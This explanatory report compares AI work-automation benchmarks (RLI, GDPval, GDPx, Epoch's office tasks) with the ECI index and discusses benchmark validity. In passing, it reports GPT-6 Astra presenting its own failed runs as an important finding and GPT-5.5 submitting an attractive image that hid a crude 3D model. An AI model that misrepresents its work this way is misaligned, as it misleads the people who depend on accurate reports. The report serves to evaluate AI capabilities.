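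The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a harder test. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes its 240 real freelance projects, which come from 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. People compare the model's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good.

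The best rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. That last figure is about 38 projects out of 240. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.)

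Better models explain only part of this rise. The newer tests also gave models more professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results, so measuring the models' progress fairly would require testing the older ones with the same setup.

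The same researchers tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. They adjusted it until it agreed with people about four earlier systems, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%, but it rated newer models far too highly.

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the correct order. But an index based on its scores would have shown a rise of about 16 points to Opus 4.8, compared with 5 points based on the human judges' scores. GPT-5.5's floor-plan project helps explain the error. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. To discover this, a judge had to open the file in the right software, which AI judges are still bad at.

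The RLI results also cast doubt on METR's use of human completion time to measure task difficulty. The automation rate stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased, when it should have fallen if longer tasks were harder for models. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail to transcribe music that a professional could write down quickly. The Center for AI Safety accepts that length predicts difficulty in fields such as coding. But hours are a poor common scale across a mixture of professions, at least while models complete so few of the projects.

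### Epoch's own office work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Six models attempted 11 tasks that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. For each task, a model got its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A full score would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. When GPT-6 Astra planned a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart.

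A model that scores 65% is probably less useful than the score suggests. Suppose a client accepts a job only if it meets all ten requirements. If a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, the client will accept about 1% of its work. At 90% per requirement, the acceptance rate is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. An index could rise smoothly over this range even though the model went from nearly useless to reliable only near the top of it. Fable 5.1 already makes an acceptable basic chart on most first tries, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it.

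In November, Hong repeated the exercise with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are tied for first on the ECI. None of the six met the standard for employees.

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released the same month, has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They argue that a test of frontier models should concentrate on work valuable enough to justify the price of using them. This disagreement is another form of the weighting problem, and their criterion leads to a very different selection of tasks.

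The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty. GDPval supplies all the information needed for each task, while one GDPx task requires the model to find it among about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. At launch the best model passed 12% of the tasks, and nearly all models scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO. SemiAnalysis notes that safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology, computer security and alignment.

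| Test | What counts | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Work at least as good as a professional's, with all information supplied | 70.9% | December 2025 |
| RLI | Freelance project at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% | Mid-2026 |
| Epoch's tasks | Average share of requirements met | 65% | October 2026 |
| GDPx | Long task passed in a simulated workplace | 12% | November 2026 |

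The results range from 12% to 71% mainly because the tests demand different things, so no single result measures the overall share of work that AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the RLI to correlate with real usefulness, but say that even high scores would not mean that models could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

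### Movement over the same months

The two kinds of evidence overlap in only a few periods.

| Period | Benchmark index | Tests of work |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to mid-2026 | ECI record from about 150 to 162.5 | RLI from 2.5% to 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | ECI from 169 to roughly 174 | 6.2 points on GDPval v2, 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam |
| October to November 2026 | ECI record from 169 to 174 | No model met Epoch's standard in either month |

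The ECI's zero is arbitrary, so its 8% rise in the first period can't be meaningfully compared with the sixfold growth in the RLI rate. Log-odds allow a fairer comparison. The RLI gained 2.0 in log-odds while the ECI gained 12.5 points, or 0.16 per ECI point. That falls between the slopes of two ordinary benchmarks in the index, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. The RLI therefore moved about as much as a typical benchmark would have, which is some evidence that the index was tracking more than skill at tests. The evidence is rough because an RLI rate of 2.5% represents only six projects. Given chance alone, the true gain could be anywhere between about 1.1 and 2.9, and the better test conditions account for part of the measured gain.

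The second comparison uses OpenAI's own results, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). GDPval v2 is an internal test with longer projects, and Agents' Last Exam gives partial credit for professional assignments with several steps. Scores on both rose with the ECI. GPT-6.2 Astra also completed Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of its predecessor's cost. The lower cost may matter more than the extra five points to someone paying for the work, but an index of scores doesn't include it.

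The third comparison may have missed gains in practical ability as the index rose, because a pass mark does not register improvement below it. A model that went from meeting 65% of the requirements to 80% would still fail. Still, the November result shows that a record score on the ECI does not mean a model can replace an office worker. Mantell and Stewart (2026), who reported the October test in *The Epoch Brief*, also noted that the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, which benchmarks cover well.

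### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Researchers in psychology and education call a test valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A test can give precise, repeatable scores without being valid. A spelling test reliably measures spelling, but it would be a poor measure of whether a pupil can write an essay.

Raji and colleagues made this argument about AI in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a children's book in which a Sesame Street character visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum holds only a few arbitrary collections, and a door marked "everything else" leads outside. They argue that benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE resemble the museum because somebody chose their contents at a particular time and for particular purposes, so no score on them can establish *general* ability.

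One reply is that a test can be informative about things it does not contain. A driving test covers a few streets, and people who pass can usually drive on others. Whether benchmarks work the same way is partly an empirical question. It depends on whether one common ability lies behind the scores or developers simply work on all the popular skills at once.

Many benchmarks provide weak support even for narrower claims. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half set out to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear or agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Other benchmarks mixed skills together. If a logic puzzle also requires a complicated answer format, a model may solve the puzzle but get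 the format wrong, and the error will be counted as poor reasoning.

Averaging over many benchmarks evens out some of these faults, but it can't correct for something that all the benchmarks omit. For example, if every test in an index supplies all the information a model needs, adding more tests of the same kind will not show whether the model can find that information itself.

Claims about the *rate* of economic progress are also hard to test, because index points and accepted projects have no common unit. It is easier to test whether the same rise in the index brings the same rise in accepted work from one year to the next. That requires several years of work tests under unchanged conditions, and the RLI is barely a year old. Even then, accepted work on a test is only a proxy for the time and money that employers save.

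| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Record scores rose | Dated scores on the same questions, from the same tester or with the same settings | A higher score on a revised version of the test |
| Tested ability rose | Gains on newly written questions of the same kind | Gains on questions that models may have seen in training |
| The pace changed | Comparable gains over at least two periods, and a new trend that predicts later scores better than the old one | A single record above the trend |
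| Economic usefulness rose at the same rate | Repeated tests of paid work with human judges and fixed conditions, together with data on time and money saved | A higher index value, or one good year on a work test |
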